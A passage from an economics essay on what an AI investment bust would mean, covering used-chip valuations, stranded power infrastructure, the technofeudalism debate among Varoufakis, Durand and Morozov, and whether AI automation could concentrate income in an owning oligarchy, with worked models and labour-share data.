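After a bust, a buyer would value an old chip more by the price of a new one than by its value in the accounts. Suppose a new chip also costs $30,000 but does four times as much work, close to Kshirsagar's figure for Blackwell's advantage over the H100 in inference. If chips last three years, the new one costs $10,000 a year, or $2,500 for the work one old chip does. The old chip has one year left, so it is worth at most $2,500 to the buyer. If chips last six years, the same work costs $1,250 a year on a new chip. The old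 chip then has four years left and is worth up to $5,000.

Either way, the buyer would pay less than 20 percent of the original price, as Doctorow expects. But one buyer would need a replacement within a year, while the other would have four years to build a business. Electricity costs would lower both values, because the new chip does more work per watt. A shortage of new chips would raise them. So would a credit squeeze, because a start-up that cannot borrow $30,000 may still be able to find $2,500.

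### Buildings and power

A large part of the spending goes on things that last longer than chips. Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that over five years 60 percent of spending on AI infrastructure will go on computing hardware, 25 percent on power and cooling, and 15 percent on construction. At those proportions, a $10 billion data centre includes about $4 billion of longer-lived assets. A newcomer that got the site for nothing would still need $6 billion to fill it with new chips. This supports a weaker version of Kshirsagar's objection, which is that a bust could make entering the industry much cheaper, though still expensive.

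The grid connection might be the most useful thing on the site. Microsoft's finance chief said in late 2025 that the company had been short of space and power rather than chips. A power connection can also serve other users, whereas a building full of specialised cooling equipment may need expensive changes before anyone but a computing company wants it.

Power plants are the closest parallel to the railroads. Thompson hopes that bankruptcies would wipe out their construction costs and leave cheap electricity, especially from solar and nuclear plants, which spend little on fuel. But the new owners of gas plants would still have to buy fuel, and natural gas may meet half of the growth in US data centres' electricity demand by 2030, according to a forecast in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.

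The usefulness of energy infrastructure after a crash would also depend on its location. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told the *Bulletin* that much of the local energy infrastructure would probably be unnecessary if many data centres closed. New power plants could serve other customers if there was enough demand, and long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many circumstances.

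Investors would lose money on this equipment, and utility customers could too. US utilities plan to invest about $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, and they are raising rates for households and small businesses to pay for it. Peskoe expects some utilities to ask regulators for permission to charge all their customers for stranded facilities. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large users such as data centres, and some want departing data centres to pay exit fees. Where those protections are missing, households could spend years paying for power lines that are no longer needed.

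### What sales after a bust would show

The autumn of 2026 offered a small preview of a bust. Hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27 percent from their peak by early November (Krugman, *After the Bubble Bursts*, 2026), but H100 rents rose in the last week of that month (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Investors had become more nervous, but customers were still renting chips. The view that a bust would spread the technology can't be properly tested unless customers cut back too.

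Prices after such a bust should be easier to follow than they were for fibre, because there are now rental indexes and organised markets for used chips. Compute Exchange opened a market for used H100s and A100s in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). But low prices alone would not show whether the bust had spread the technology. Chips might be cheap because there were too many, as with fibre, or because nobody could run them profitably.

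Evidence of what happened to the chips after they were sold would be more useful. Suppose a neocloud failed in 2027 and its lenders sold its two-year-old Blackwell chips for a tenth of their original price. Kshirsagar's objection would look much weaker if paying customers were still using most of the chips in 2030 and many belonged to companies other than the hyperscalers. He would have been right if the buyers had switched most of them off within a year because the rent did not cover the running costs.

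The chips might also run for years in universities and film studios without helping anyone compete with a hyperscaler. That would support Doctorow's prediction about cheap hardware, but also fit Kshirsagar's argument about competition. Evidence that a bust had opened up the industry would have to show newcomers using the cheap chips, or new ones in cheap buildings, to win customers from the largest firms and keep those customers when the chips needed replacing.

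## The view that technofeudal power would outlast a bust

Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's finance minister during the debt crisis of 2015, thinks the owners of platforms such as Amazon's shop, Google's search engine and Apple's app store would keep their power through an AI crash, because most of it doesn't come from selling AI. A start-up that bought cheap chips after a bust would still need customers, and it might have to reach them through one of those platforms. WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024) sums up Varoufakis's argument as the claim that the tech giants have overthrown capitalism.

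Varoufakis calls the result technofeudalism, an economy centred on platform owners' rents. He presented the thesis to general readers in a 2023 book. Many Marxists attacked it, and he replied in August 2026 in *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism* (Varoufakis, 2026).

### Cloud capital and cloud rent

For Marxists, capital includes equipment made to produce other things for sale, such as Henry Ford's assembly line. The owner pays workers less than the value they add and keeps much of the difference as profit. Varoufakis thinks the largest technology companies also own what he calls cloud capital, networked machines built to modify behaviour rather than to produce goods for sale. Its owners take a cut from sellers and users, which he calls cloud rent.

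One of Varoufakis's examples is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Users teach it what they like, it gives them useful advice, and they come to trust it. It then recommends another company's product, and Amazon takes up to 40 percent of the price. *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (Varoufakis, 2025) describes the same process when someone searches Amazon for an espresso machine. The manufacturer accepts the charge because its machine would otherwise lose its place at the top of the search results.

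If Amazon takes 40 percent of the price of a $200 espresso machine, it gets $80. Its charges to sellers often cover storage, delivery and advertising, so some of that $80 may not be economic rent. If the manufacturer could buy those services elsewhere for $50, the rent would be $30. Varoufakis concedes that rents are hard to separate from profits, because both appear in the same column of company accounts.

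Amazon sells a service for an ordinary profit when it rents a server to a carmaker, but it is using cloud capital when the same server steers shoppers towards a particular bicycle. The difference matters in a bust because most of the money in the AI boom is being spent on machines that could do either job.

Varoufakis accepts that rent has existed throughout the history of capitalism. Landlords collected it, and the industrial giants of the twentieth century added monopoly rents. He rejects the popular idea that personal data is the new land. He argues that if a law giving people ownership of their data could end the system, the system was never very different from capitalism.

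Varoufakis does consider the unpaid work of users new. A factory owner must pay someone to build another machine, but people who post on Instagram improve Meta's cloud capital for free. Each post also gives them more to lose if they leave. He calls these users cloud serfs, and workers managed by algorithms cloud proles. He says Uber, for example, offers reluctant drivers higher rates until they depend on the app, perhaps after borrowing to buy a better car, and then cuts their pay.

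### Amazon and the Soviet planners

Varoufakis argues that Amazon's shop isn't a market. He compares it to Gosplan, the Soviet agency that matched producers of steel, food and clothes with the people who needed them and set prices afterwards. Amazon's software similarly selects which sellers a shopper will see. Buyers facing an ordinary monopoly can at least talk to each other, but Amazon's shoppers can't do that or approach a seller unless the software allows it.

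The comparison works better for search results than for prices. Independent sellers on Amazon set their own prices, which Soviet factories couldn't do, and a shopper can look up the same espresso machine on another website. Varoufakis replies that personalised pricing is making it useless to compare prices this way. He accuses Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, of using customers' past behaviour to charge them different prices. If two neighbours see different prices for the same milk, neither can easily tell which shop is cheaper. He says every major US retailer now copies this practice, but he gives no figures.

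The word "feudalism" has caused much of the argument. Jacobin's *We’re Still Living Under Capitalism, Not “Techno-Feudalism”* (2023) read the book as describing a kind of return to the past. Varoufakis denies this. He says feudal lords could live off land without investing much in it, while technology companies spend trillions of dollars on machines they must keep improving. In his view, capital is more powerful than ever and has used that power to replace markets.

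### Which part of AI is the bubble

In February, Varoufakis's *Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026) applied the theory to an AI crash. He says that AI is a bubble but that it will also prove the doubters wrong, because he thinks companies use AI in two quite different ways.

The first is to sell it. A ChatGPT subscription is a commodity, like a newspaper subscription or car insurance, and Varoufakis thinks this business is a bubble. He argues that the cost of large language models rises exponentially while subscription income rises roughly linearly, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how easily a rival could undercut the sellers when it released a cheap model in January 2025.

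The second use of AI is to make cloud capital better at influencing people. An AI version of Alexa could remember years of conversations, learn when its owner was lonely or in a hurry, and predict how far it could push a recommendation before the owner objected. Varoufakis expects people to become so attached to such assistants that changing to a rival would feel like a divorce. He thinks this use will survive any bust, and that companies selling subscriptions will have to switch to collecting cloud rents or fail.

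Varoufakis argues that existing platforms could afford that switch more easily because, unlike OpenAI, they have income from older businesses. Reports in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had missed its target gave some support to the first half of his forecast. There is much less evidence for the second half, which depends on people being as loyal to AI assistants as he expects.

A recession would also reduce cloud rents. Suppose shoppers spend $100 billion a year on a platform that keeps 30 percent, or $30 billion. If they spend a tenth less, the platform's share falls to $27 billion, but its power over sellers is unchanged because they still have to pay 30 percent. Varoufakis's forecast is mainly about that power, so it would be refuted if the percentage platforms could charge fell during a crash, but not if only their revenue did.

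The two uses are not as separate as they would need to be for Varoufakis's forecast to hold. Much of the hyperscalers' spending is meant to earn money by renting out computing, which he classes as ordinary capitalism. He argues that many customers, such as Uber and Airbnb, use the rented servers to run cloud capital of their own. But he also says that Amazon's servers run software for industrial robots, and a manufacturer that cancelled its contract would hurt Amazon as it would any other supplier. A bust could therefore seriously damage the companies he expects to survive it.

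### Predators and prey

In the February article, Varoufakis compares platforms to predators and the rest of the economy to their prey. Platforms take so much from other businesses that those businesses decline, which leaves the platforms with less to take. The other businesses then recover, and the platforms take more again.

One sentence in the article mistakenly reverses the two sectors, with value created in the technofeudal sector and captured by the capitalist one. The August essay makes clear that he thinks all value comes from the productive sector, where people make goods and machines, and that the technofeudal sector only takes a share of it.

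The article contains no equations, but the standard predator-prey model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, can illustrate the idea. The match between the model and the two sectors is an illustration and does not come from Varoufakis. Let P be the amount of productive capital (the prey) and C the amount of cloud capital (the predators):

dP/dt = gP − bPC

dC/dt = ePC − mC

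The left-hand sides are the speeds at which P and C change. Productive capital would grow at the rate g if there were no cloud rents, and b measures how much cloud capital slows that growth. Cloud capital would shrink at the rate m if there were no productive capital to take from, and e measures how much productive capital adds to its growth.

Suppose P and C are in trillions of dollars, g is 4 percent a year, b is 0.01, e is 0.005 and m is 10 percent a year. The two sectors are in balance when P is 20 and C is 4. If C rises to 6, productive capital starts to shrink by 2 percent a year. By the time P has fallen to 16, cloud capital is shrinking too. Once C drops below 4, productive capital recovers, and when P passes 20, cloud capital starts growing again. The cycle repeats forever, and neither sector disappears.

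So the collapse that Varoufakis predicts requires more than the comparison with predators. Platforms' wage bills must also shrink relative to their rents, leaving people with less money to spend. In the model, weaker spending would reduce g. If g fell from 4 to 2 percent, the average amount of cloud capital over a cycle would halve, while the average amount of productive capital would stay the same. Both sectors would dwindle towards nothing only if g became negative, meaning that productive capital would shrink even without cloud rents.

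Varoufakis has his own pair of equations in the August essay, based on work by the economist Richard Goodwin. They follow rates of return instead of amounts of capital:

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = β(π* − π)

Here π is the rate of profit in the productive sector, and ρ is cloud rent divided by what platforms spend on cloud capital and wages. The starred letters are thresholds, and α and β set how fast π and ρ change. When ρ is above its threshold, capital moves from the productive sector to the platforms, and the firms that remain earn a higher rate of profit. When π is above its threshold, the platforms have built too much cloud capital and ρ falls.

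These equations also produce cycles that repeat endlessly without fading. Each cycle includes a period when profits and cloud rents are both falling, which resembles the aftermath of a bust. Cloud rents then start to recover while profits are still falling, so the platforms come out of the slump first. This part of the model supports his forecast about a crash. The final collapse would come later, and he doesn't try to date it.

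In this version the collapse depends on both thresholds falling as cloud capital accumulates, and Varoufakis's argument for that has a gap. Suppose cloud capital makes up 80 percent of a platform's spending and wages the other 20 percent. If the platform increases its cloud capital by 1 percent, its total spending rises by 0.8 percent, so ρ goes up only if rents rise by more than 0.8 percent. Varoufakis derives this condition correctly but reverses it when he explains it in words. As the wage share of spending shrinks, the required increase in rents gets closer to 1 percent, which helps his case. But he also expects rents to become more responsive to cloud capital, and he gives no good reason why this wouldn't be enough to keep ρ rising.

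The premise about wages also has a problem of scale. Technology companies pay only a small part of all wages, so a smaller payroll at Meta would hardly affect sales of furniture or cars. For such sales to fall much, wages would have to fall across the economy. *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity* (Varufakis, 2026), a Czech version of an article he published in November, predicts that AI will raise output per worker while total wages and the profit rates of capitalist firms collapse.

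Platform owners' spending can also make up for some of the lost demand. A company that collects $10 billion in cloud rent and spends it on a data centre pays builders and electricians, who then spend their wages. Hyperscalers have been spending on this scale throughout the boom. If they stopped building after a bust but kept collecting rents, more of the money would stay in their accounts, and Varoufakis's fear about demand would become more plausible.

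### Durand's road toll and Kotkin's barons

The French economist Cédric Durand published a book on technofeudalism in 2020, three years before Varoufakis did. Durand puts less weight than Varoufakis on the manipulation of shoppers and more on control over the information companies need to coordinate their work. For instance, a supplier that sells through Walmart feeds its stock levels into Walmart's computer system, and those data determine its orders.

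Durand (2022), in *Scouting capital's frontiers*, borrows a definition of feudalism from the historian Guy Bois, which combines small-scale production by individuals with a levy that lords could collect because they held political power. Durand accepts that small-scale individual production is nothing like the modern economy, in which millions of strangers depend on each other's work. But he thinks the levy does resemble what platforms do, and he compares their income to a road toll.

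Durand accepts that platforms can lose their dominance. MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, and Facebook soon made it irrelevant. A social network that grows because everyone's friends are joining can shrink just as quickly when they leave. He thinks dominant platforms have become harder to displace, because a challenger now needs huge data centres as well as users.

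On the political right, the American writer Joel Kotkin makes a similar forecast in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He expects the stock bubble to burst and the established companies to stay on top because their other income is secure. He compares their relationship with politicians to that of the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede in 1215. He also says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. That is weak evidence of lasting power, because a company's market value would be the first thing to fall in a crash.

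Governments' dependence on the companies might last longer. Varoufakis points out that states now store their archives, health data and even military software on systems rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A health ministry that keeps its records on Microsoft's servers would still need those servers if Microsoft's share price halved.

Durand (2025) adds in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* that the Trump administration has brought technology executives into a military advisory body and encouraged private digital currencies that could weaken central banks. He doesn't regard technofeudalism as an inevitable result of the technology, because China has kept its technology companies under much tighter control. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* describes two interpretations of the billionaires' presence at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Some observers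 thought the billionaires could now shape policy for their own benefit, while others thought they were paying tribute to a president who could hurt them. A bust would help to show who was right, because the companies might then ask for favours that the government could refuse.

### Morozov's objection

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, thinks all this is ordinary capitalism, and has argued with Durand about it since 2022. His main objection, which Durand summarises fairly, is that Google and Amazon would have no reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on research and development if they were lazy landlords. Morozov adds that capitalists have always used force, political favours and cheap resources alongside normal production, so their use of these methods doesn't prove that capitalism has ended.

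In August 2025 Morozov extended the argument to AI. By Durand's account, he pointed out that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year and were cutting prices to take customers from each other. He also argued that they were selling other companies a tool, as Siemens sells industrial equipment, and that a carmaker pays for cloud computing because it helps to make cars.

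Durand's first reply, in 2022, was that companies can invest to gain control. A platform may spend billions on research and data centres so that nobody else can coordinate its customers' business. He also argued that if technology companies behaved like normal capitalists, the whole economy should look healthier. But over half a century, investment had fallen as a share of national income in the rich countries. The profit gap between companies had also grown. In the 1970s, a US company at the 90th percentile for profits earned 2.1 times as much as the median company. By 2017, it earned more than six times as much.

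In his second reply, in December 2025, Durand relied on figures for the euro area, Britain and the United States. Net private investment, which is investment minus the wear on existing assets, collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and had not recovered by 2024. Growth in output per hour had been slowing since the mid-1990s. Durand thinks payments to technology companies make investment less profitable for other businesses. He compares the technology companies' own investment to the money feudal lords spent on castles and wars to outdo each other.

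The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Productivity growth began to slow before Google existed, and investment fell because of a banking crisis. Durand acknowledges that inequality, finance and government policy also played a part, but he still considers the figures enough to refute Morozov. The figures show that the technology companies' investment hasn't produced a general boom, but not that platform fees caused the weakness.

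Durand's figures also stop in 2024, before much of the AI spending. If net investment has risen since then, he could say that the money went on gaining control, but then both low and high investment would support his theory. He would need to show that a particular data centre was built to control customers rather than to serve them, and the same building may well do both.

Varoufakis answers Morozov differently, arguing that search results can't be a commodity in Marx's sense because nobody buys them. Morozov treats them as a commodity that Google produces, which would make Google a normal capitalist firm. This disagreement is largely about definitions, since Google sells advertising space next to the results either way.

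### Surplus capital in search of a use

Some Marxists explain the AI boom without using the ideas of cloud capital or feudalism. They draw on *Monopoly Capital* (1966), in which the American economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued that large companies facing little competition earn more than they can profitably reinvest in production. The surplus must then be absorbed by other outlets, such as advertising, military contracts or financial speculation. On this reading, AI is the latest outlet. Investors fund data centres because they have few better uses for their money, and the promise of enormous future returns lets them put off asking whether customers want what they are building.

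Durand thinks the growth of technology companies has helped to cause economic stagnation, while in the surplus-capital account, stagnation is the reason so much money is flowing into AI. The timing fits the second view better, since weak investment and slow productivity growth came long before the AI boom.

If AI is mainly somewhere to put spare money, a crash would destroy much of that money's value without removing the reason it was invested there, and investors would eventually start another boom in something else. The largest companies might still gain by buying weaker ones, as Wheeler and Blakeley expect, but they could do so without any special power over people's desires.

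The theory does not easily explain why the money went into AI. Investors with too much capital could have put it into housing or green energy, and the theory would have fitted those booms just as well. Hyperscalers' finances also complicate the theory, because most of the biggest spenders now have negative free cash flow. The surplus, if there is one, must therefore belong largely to the funds and investors who finance them.

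### Claims that evidence could settle

Data can't settle whether to call the present economy capitalist. Komlosy (2026), in *Rezension*, a German review of Varoufakis's book, considers his diagnosis strong but the name wrong, because there are data centres and profits behind the cloud. Varoufakis says that both names are defensible and the choice is a matter of judgement. He prefers "technofeudalism" because Adam Smith wrote about commercial society in the 1770s, when the feudal part of the British economy was still bigger than the capitalist part. Durand suggests that the system will have changed when income from control exceeds income from the ordinary exploitation of workers, but he doesn't say how to measure the two.

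The claim about rent is easier to test. If platforms hold the power that Varoufakis describes, they should be able to keep or even raise their percentage cut in a recession while sellers' profits fall. It would be good evidence for him if Amazon sellers still had to pay the same 40 percent when sales were poor. If Amazon had to lower its charges to stop sellers from leaving, that would suggest ordinary competition. The test would have to exclude delivery and storage charges, because otherwise a rise in fuel prices could look like a rise in rent.

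Researchers could test the value of assistants such as Alexa in a similar way. Henry Snow, who wrote Jacobin's critique of the book, described Alexa as a multibillion-dollar write-off. Varoufakis replies that it earns rents which Amazon's accountants record elsewhere, as when an owner asks Alexa to order milk. Comparing similar households with and without the device would show whether it makes people buy more from Amazon. Without such evidence, he could dismiss any loss by saying that the rents were recorded elsewhere.

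Snow also argued that users aren't serfs because they leave platforms all the time. Varoufakis accepts that they are free to leave but thinks leaving keeps getting harder. The number of people who leave is a poor measure of this, because satisfied customers stay too. A better measure would be how many leave after a platform raises its fees or makes its service worse. For AI assistants, a useful experiment would let people move their whole history to a rival in a few minutes. If many of them then moved, the difficulty of transferring their data had been keeping them with the old assistant. If they stayed, they might have been attached to it, as Varoufakis fears, or simply have liked it.

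Regulators could run something close to that experiment by making platforms interoperable, as Varoufakis proposes, so that people could use one company's service to reach users of another, as they can with email. He regards this as a small first step towards public control of cloud capital. If interoperability were enough to lower platforms' fees, their power would be easier to remove than his theory suggests.

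One way to test Durand's claim that platform fees hold back investment is to compare hotels that get most of their bookings through booking websites, and so pay large commissions, with hotels that have many regular guests and pay much less. If he is right, the first group should renovate less, even when the hotels have similar rooms and local markets. A bust would provide another test. If AI companies cut their spending while platform fees stayed high, Durand would expect investment in the rest of the economy to remain weak. A strong recovery in investment among the businesses that pay those fees would count against him.

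## The view that AI's success, not a bust, would create an oligarchy

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) thinks technofeudalism is a smaller break with the past than it sounds, because the platform owners in Varoufakis's account still need people to write their software, sell through their shops and buy things. He worries more about what would happen if the owners stopped needing people.

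On this view, an automation oligarchy would form because AI succeeded. Proponents usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and some also assume robots that can do physical work. Carvalho presents the worst outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

### From lost wages to lost leverage

Most people live on wages. If software can do a translator's job for a tenth of the price, customers will pay the owners of the software and the computers it runs on instead of the translator. Machines replaced hand-weavers in the same way, but displaced workers could eventually move to jobs that needed more thought. Carvalho worries that AI will take those jobs too. He also expects people to stop learning skills that they think AI will soon have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes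 a similar point about employers, who have little reason to train staff they expect to replace.

Carvalho illustrates the end of this process with a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. An AI system receives $100,000 and has a few months to design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price and sell the result. The main person still involved is the owner of the $100,000. Rich investors now often struggle to find and keep talented people, but they could run as many copies of a talented AI system as they could afford.

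Workers who are no longer needed also lose the power to halt production by striking. A dock strike hurts a shipping company because its cargo sits in the harbour, but the company could ignore a strike at a port where machines ran the cranes and did the paperwork. Kulveit and colleagues add that consumers would lose influence, since a boycott by people with little money costs a company little.

Governments would then lose income tax just as more people needed benefits. Carvalho expects them to turn to the AI companies for revenue, which would give those companies a say in what governments paid for. He also describes a more extreme case, in which a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots that grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars, pays wages or buys groceries, so there are no transactions to tax.

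Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives off AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil and needs little from its citizens. Such a state can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing that money with them. States that depend on skilled workers have had to educate them, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. But oil money does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives probably matter a great deal.

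Finally, people could lose the ability to frighten their rulers. Carvalho argues that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely to prevent riots and strikes. Police and soldiers come from the population they control, and they sometimes refuse orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would make a government less dependent on their cooperation.

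Carvalho thinks this could happen no matter how competitive the AI industry was. If a thousand companies sold cheap AI, employers could still use it to replace their workers. So the cheap chips and open models that Doctorow hopes for would not prevent it, and it could happen without the takeovers that Wheeler and Blakeley fear. The winners would be a larger group that included everyone with substantial property.

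Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that the owners would stay in charge. Companies that kept decisions with humans might lose business to companies that let AI decide, and owners could end up controlling little. Everyone else might still live comfortably on benefits or dividends but have almost no influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In their worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

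### Ten times as many machines

Better machines do not necessarily reduce workers' share of income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers as an example. When hammers are plentiful and hands are scarce, an extra hammer is worth little and each pair of hands is worth more, unless the hammers can swing themselves.

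Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how readily firms swap labour for capital when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10 percent compared with the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. A standard formula for output, the constant-elasticity production function, is:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

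Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight of capital in production and σ is the elasticity. If competition makes firms pay for capital and labour according to what an extra unit of each adds to output, capital's share of income is:

S = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $40 goes to the owners of capital and $60 to workers. Setting K and L to 1 makes a equal to 0.4. Capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is the square root of 10, or about 3.16. Capital's share rises to 1.26 divided by 1.86, or 68 percent. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and capital's share falls to 0.04 divided by 0.64, or 6 percent.

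| Elasticity | Output | Owners' income | Workers' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $156 | $10 | $146 | 6% |
| 1 | $251 | $100 | $151 | 40% |
| 2 | $348 | $236 | $112 | 68% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | $460 | $400 | $60 | 87% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners earn a quarter as much from ten times as many machines. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of desert oases, who would ruin their business if they all dug new wells until the desert became a swamp. With an elasticity of 2, the machine owners' income rises almost sixfold.

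As machines accumulate, capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, and falls towards zero if it is below 1. The same stock of robots could therefore produce an oligarchy or a golden age for workers, depending on an elasticity that nobody can observe directly.

Workers' incomes nearly double when the elasticity is 2, even though their share of the total falls from 60 to 32 percent. The oligarchy argument mostly concerns the share, because a group's political influence depends on how much it has compared with others. Even if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, workers earn their original $60. Wages could fall below that in this model only if people and machines competed for something scarce, such as land or energy, as in Kulveit and colleagues' worst case.

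AI could also change the weight a by taking over tasks that only people could do. If a rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while the amounts of capital and labour stayed at 1, capital's share would rise to 60 percent whatever the elasticity was.

A high capital share also matters less if most people own capital, but at present they don't. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all. Property, mainly homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house is of little use to an automated economy.

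### Estimates from a world that still needs workers

Most studies put the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital in the United States was not highly substitutable for labour. In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel accept the review's finding and use it to argue that Piketty was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers, but they think he will be right once machines can do without them.

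The estimates can't settle the argument about AI because they come from decades when no machine could do most of an office worker's job. They show how much AI would have to change the economy, but not whether it will.

Workers' share of American income has been falling anyway. The latest official figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the third-quarter share was 1.6 percent (slightly less than one percentage point) lower than a year earlier.

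By a broader Commerce Department measure, which covers the whole economy, wages and benefits were 49.6 percent of income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Their share was 58 percent in 1980 and 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). At the 1980 share, the average employed American would have received $12,000 more a year.

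Most of the fall in workers' share of income happened too early for AI to explain it. The Bureau's measure averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 61.7 percent in the 1990s, and has averaged 55.5 percent since the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the latest figures also mostly predate AI. Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) attributes those gains to a decade of automation, to capital spending and to employers who hired too many people after the pandemic and then cut back.

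Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* blames the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, corporate tax cuts and hostility to unions for worsening an old trend. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that there is little to explain. It points out that national accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and that rental income rose by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 percent. That could account for part of the fall in the Commerce Department's measure, but not for the fall in the Bureau's, which covers businesses and leaves out owner-occupied homes.

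The formula also makes it hard to attribute the rise in capital's share to the accumulation of machines alone. If that share includes everything that doesn't go to workers, it rose from 36.1 percent in early 2000 to 47.2 percent in mid-2026. With an elasticity of 2, this rise would require about two and a half times as much capital per unit of labour. Capital per unit of labour would have had to shrink by more than a third if the elasticity were 0.5, and it did not. So if the usual estimates of the elasticity are right, something else must explain the rise, perhaps the automation of particular tasks, higher profit margins or workers' weaker bargaining power.

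The best evidence that AI might raise the elasticity comes from tests of what it can do. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

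Such a fast rise, from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months, makes the assumption behind the oligarchy argument much more plausible, but it does not mean that AI can replace 41 percent of workers. The index covers only projects that a client can describe in advance and receive as files, which leaves out the work of nurses, electricians and managers. A client who doesn't know which four projects in ten will succeed also needs somebody to check all ten. The labour share would show whether employers were replacing people, but it was falling long before the index existed.

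### Bottlenecks, obsolescence and competition

If AI can do almost everything, whatever it can't do becomes more valuable. Suppose fitting a new kitchen costs $500 for design and $500 for installation. AI cuts the design cost to $5, but installation still needs a person. Even if the installer's wage doesn't change, labour's share of the total is now 99 percent, compared with at most 100 percent when people did both jobs, and cheaper kitchens bring in more customers. Trammell and Patel accept that workers' share of income could rise in a world like this, but they expect the bottlenecks to disappear eventually because automating the remaining work would be so profitable.

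Bottlenecks help the people who can do the scarce work. Displaced designers benefit only if they can become installers, and if many did, competition for jobs would hold down installers' wages. A lasting bottleneck might therefore protect workers' overall share while some workers gained much more than others.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts it would approach 100 percent. People invest only if they expect to earn back what their machines lose in value each year, plus some compensation for waiting. As machines multiply, each extra one earns less. Once the return falls to that minimum, investors only replace what wears out, and the capital share stops rising.

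For example, suppose that in the $100 economy the elasticity is 2 and machines earn 20 percent of their value a year. Machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers want another 5 percent, so investors keep adding machines until the return falls to 10 percent. By the formula, capital has then grown to 36 times its starting amount. Output is $900, and capital's share is 80 percent. Workers' share has fallen to 20 percent, but their income has tripled to $180.

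Albrecht expects a limit mainly because of obsolescence. Rapid progress makes AI better at replacing people, but it also makes last year's AI less valuable. He thinks advanced AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year, so machines would have to earn about 33 percent a year to be worth buying. In the example, they earn only 20 percent, so nobody would buy more. Kshirsagar and the optimists also disagree about how long chips last, but here short-lived chips would protect workers.

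But an 80 percent capital share would still worry anyone concerned about oligarchy. Albrecht shows that workers need not end up with nothing, but doesn't show that they would keep their political influence. If a tenth of the population owned most of the capital in Albrecht's example, that tenth would receive most of the country's income.

Competition between AI companies could lower their prices and profits. Carvalho thinks the profits might then go to companies that build applications on AI models, much as the internet's largest fortunes went to companies that used the networks. But an employer that replaced its staff with cheap AI would still have stopped paying wages, and the savings would be split between its shareholders and its customers. Competition therefore changes which owners profit, but it helps workers mainly through lower prices, and only if they still have incomes to spend.

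### Taxing or sharing the machines

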